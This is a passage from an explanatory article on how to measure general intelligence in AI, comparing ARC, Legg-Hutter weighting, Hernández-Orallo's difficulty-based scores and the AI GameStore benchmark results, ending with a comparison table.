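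ARC may also rely more on human ways of thinking than its list of assumptions suggests. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, argue that its puzzles depend on human visual habits, such as treating touching squares of one colour as an object. They prefer worlds defined by explicit rules about which patterns may appear on a grid, because general intelligence need not resemble ours. They trained a small neural network on 500 such worlds. In new worlds that combined familiar rules in new ways, the network solved 99% of puzzles when given a description of the rules and 95% when given two solved examples instead. But Gangloff and Hůla chose rules that resemble Sudoku and its variants, so human taste still shaped the worlds.

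### Should people be the reference point?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that human intelligence is specialised. But in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they draw the opposite conclusion, that benchmarks tied to human performance would limit AI to human tasks for no good reason. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

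Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems when all three are realistically limited. Hassabis and Musk may be right in principle, but this kind of generality doesn't help measure intelligence, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would have it too.

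Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the Legg-Hutter definition, arguing that no agent with finite resources can perform well in every computable environment. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add that energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. Neither point weakens the definition much. Legg and Hutter had already answered the no-free-lunch objection by noting that they weight environments unequally, and a measure can rank agents even if none of them gets close to the maximum score.

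They would aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This goal removes the human ceiling, though human tasks still set the minimum. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns. The weak point is that they leave "useful" undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as options, and say that the choice hardly affects their argument.

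The choice of weights can change which system a measure ranks higher. Suppose one system learns a new language in an hour and a new laboratory technique in ten, while another takes ten hours for the language and one for the technique. The first adapts faster overall if the language counts for more, and the second if the technique does. A measure can average speed of learning instead of reward, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

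### Difficulty instead of simplicity

Hernández-Orallo's alternative still aims to cover all tasks but groups them differently. Its basic idea, from *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013), is that an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it. The length of the environment's program doesn't matter, so padding a trivial task no longer makes it count as hard.

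Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, turned this into a score. A policy passes a task if its expected reward is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance such as 0.1. The difficulty of the task is the length in bits of the shortest policy that passes:

h(μ) = min { length of π : expected reward of π in μ ≥ 1 − ε }

An environment that rewards everything has a difficulty of about 1, even if its program contains a million bits of irrelevant detail. If an environment never gives a reward, its difficulty is infinite because no policy passes. A tester can ignore both kinds because they fall at the extremes of the scale.

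The score is then the sum, over all difficulty levels, of the share of tasks the agent passes at each level. This sum is finite even if all of the infinitely many levels count equally, whereas a sum over infinitely many environments needs shrinking weights. If an agent's program has 80 bits, it can't pass any task of difficulty 81 or more, because passing would by definition make the task's difficulty 80 or less. Every level above 80 therefore adds zero to the agent's score.

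The weight given to each difficulty level determines how much hard tasks matter. Suppose one agent passes everything up to difficulty 10 and another passes everything up to 20. If each level has a weight of 1, they score 10 and 20. If the weights start at 1/2 and halve at each level, they score about 0.999 and 0.999999.

Two agents can get the same score in very different ways, so *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) adds a measure of how erratic an agent is. An agent that passes every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a score of 10 and a spread of 0, while one that passes half the tasks at every level up to 20 has the same score but a spread of 10. *I.G* calls the inverse of the spread "generality". It also calculates how much storage an agent would need to get a high score by memorising solutions. Storing every possible solution of up to 20 bits takes about 40 million bits, and going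 up to 40 bits takes about 86 trillion. An agent therefore has to learn to score highly on a wide range of tasks, which partly answers Chollet's objection.

### Time and the return of the universal distribution

Policy length alone can badly underestimate a task's difficulty. Suppose an environment gives a reward only after the agent enters a 20-bit password, and allows unlimited attempts. A policy that contains the password needs about 20 bits to store it. A policy that tries every code is much shorter, so the task counts as very easy by length, even though the search may take a million attempts. Levin's Kt corrects this by adding the logarithm of the running time. A million attempts add about 20 bits, so the difficulty is roughly the same whichever policy is used to measure it.

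*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it. For example, there are about a million 20-bit programs. If each one needs 1,000 steps per trial and ten trials to rule out luck, the search takes about 10 billion steps, so the difficulty is about 33 using a base-2 logarithm.

But the proof that the sum is finite no longer holds when time is counted, because a short policy that runs for a very long time can pass tasks at any difficulty level. The tester has to limit the running time, set a maximum difficulty or bring back decreasing weights.

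Infinitely many tasks can share the same difficulty, so they can't all have equal weight. The 2014 paper therefore also uses the universal distribution within each difficulty level, weighting tasks by 2^-K(μ). Hernández-Orallo's *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* describes a version with one more stage. It gives equal weight to all difficulties, then to all policies of a given difficulty, and uses the universal distribution only to choose a task that the policy solves. The aim is to test a variety of solutions and not merely a variety of task descriptions.

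Hernández-Orallo argues that the choice of reference machine now matters less. Changing the machine moves tasks up or down the difficulty scale by a limited number of bits, whereas in the Legg-Hutter score it can multiply their weights by huge factors. That is true of the scale, but the weights within each difficulty level still depend on the machine as they do in the Legg-Hutter score. A machine that gives most weight to a single environment can now distort only one level, changing a score by at most 1, but a machine that does this at every level could still reverse a ranking.

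High difficulty also doesn't guarantee that a task calls for intelligence. Guessing a 200-bit password in one try has a difficulty of about 200, but only luck or prior knowledge would let an agent succeed. The task's program is about as short as a program for such a hard task can be, because a passing policy can usually be computed from the environment's program. Tasks like this would therefore probably keep a noticeable share of the weight at every high level of difficulty.

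Weighting by difficulty also doesn't guarantee that tasks will include other agents. The 2013 paper notes that a game's difficulty depends mostly on the opponents, so adding an able opponent can move a task up the scale. But a fixed pass mark suits puzzles better than contests between equals. In matching pennies, for example, no policy can count on winning 90% of rounds against an opponent that plays at random, so with ε at 0.1 the game has infinite difficulty and drops out of the score.

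Calculating difficulty takes a lot of computation because it requires searching for the shortest or fastest policy. Hernández-Orallo replies that designers of human intelligence tests also spend most of their effort choosing good questions, and that a few informative tasks are better than thousands of useless ones. The 2018 paper suggests substitutes that are easier to obtain, such as the success rate of people or of existing AI systems. These are practical, but they make the measure depend on a particular population again, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

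### Games made by people for people

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo co-authored, openly accepts that dependence. It proposes testing AI on all the games people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. It rejects universal distributions for this purpose because most of the weight would go to games nobody would build or want to play. The paper argues that people design games partly as practice for real life, so the whole collection should exercise most of the abilities people need.

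The first version covers a small part of this space. The researchers collected 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept popular, well-reviewed games and used a language model to judge which ones would work as short browser games with a score. Another language model wrote simplified versions of the 100 games that remained. The researchers played each one and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game.

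The 106 human participants each played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models that can process images played all 100 games three times. Because the models are slow, each game paused after every second of play so the model could analyze recent screenshots, update its notes and choose its next moves.

The best model reached 8.5% of the human median. The top six models were too close together to separate statistically. Many of them spent at least 20 minutes on games that people played for two minutes. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on games that need little timing.

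The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The models got almost nowhere on 30–40% of the games, and the researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. If a model scored 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65, its geometric mean would be 8.5%, but its ordinary average would be about 18%. People were far ahead by either measure, but the 8.5% reflects a mixture of total failure and partial success more than a uniform tenfold gap.

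It also describes older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. No scores for newer models on these games appear to have been published, so the figure shouldn't be taken as the current state of AI. The nearest later evidence comes from a different test, in which the research group Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, with the rulebook and their own notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21 and barely improved with practice. Epoch AI has since extended the test to later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, so those three models' results also describe only one generation of systems.

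AI GameStore gives people and models the same playing time, but its comparison doesn't include Chollet's correction for prior experience. That correction would matter here because many adults have played similar phone games for years, while a model may have read about them without ever playing.

The games also involve very little social reasoning. Three annotators rated the demand for it from 0 to 5, and the average was 0.5. A rating of 1 means noticing something like an enemy that walks back and forth. People invent plenty of social games, so the low average probably reflects the filters, which favoured games that last a few minutes and excluded ones like poker that require special knowledge. Ying and colleagues list richer games with several agents among their next steps.

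### The same five questions for each proposal

| Weighting | Tied to humans? | Useful beyond human ability? | Main arbitrary choices | Other agents? | Practical? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended tasks | Only if the tasks are human ones | Yes | The class of tasks, the reference machine | If the class includes them | Nobody knows the everyday distribution |
| Bounded numerical programs | Slightly | Yes, up to the size limit | Language, limits, weights | Rare | Yes |
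| Learning efficiency over human tasks | Deliberately | Yes, but only on those tasks | Range of tasks, list of innate knowledge | As a concept only | Puzzles are, measuring prior knowledge is not |
| Levels of difficulty | Not in theory | Yes | Pass mark, weights within levels | Not guaranteed | Difficulty is costly to calculate |
| Human games | Deliberately | Partly | Stores, filters | Few so far | Yes |
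| Speed at useful tasks | Human tasks are the minimum | Yes | What counts as useful | If they count as useful | Not without an agreed set of tasks |

The first two columns differ because a task can be human and still separate agents far above human level. Chess is a human invention, yet it can rank programs that all beat Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to show how limited people are, but it also shows that human games needn't limit measurement to human level, though a puzzle with a fixed solution can. For AI GameStore to remain useful as models improve, games with capable opponents may therefore matter more than a larger number of short single-player games.
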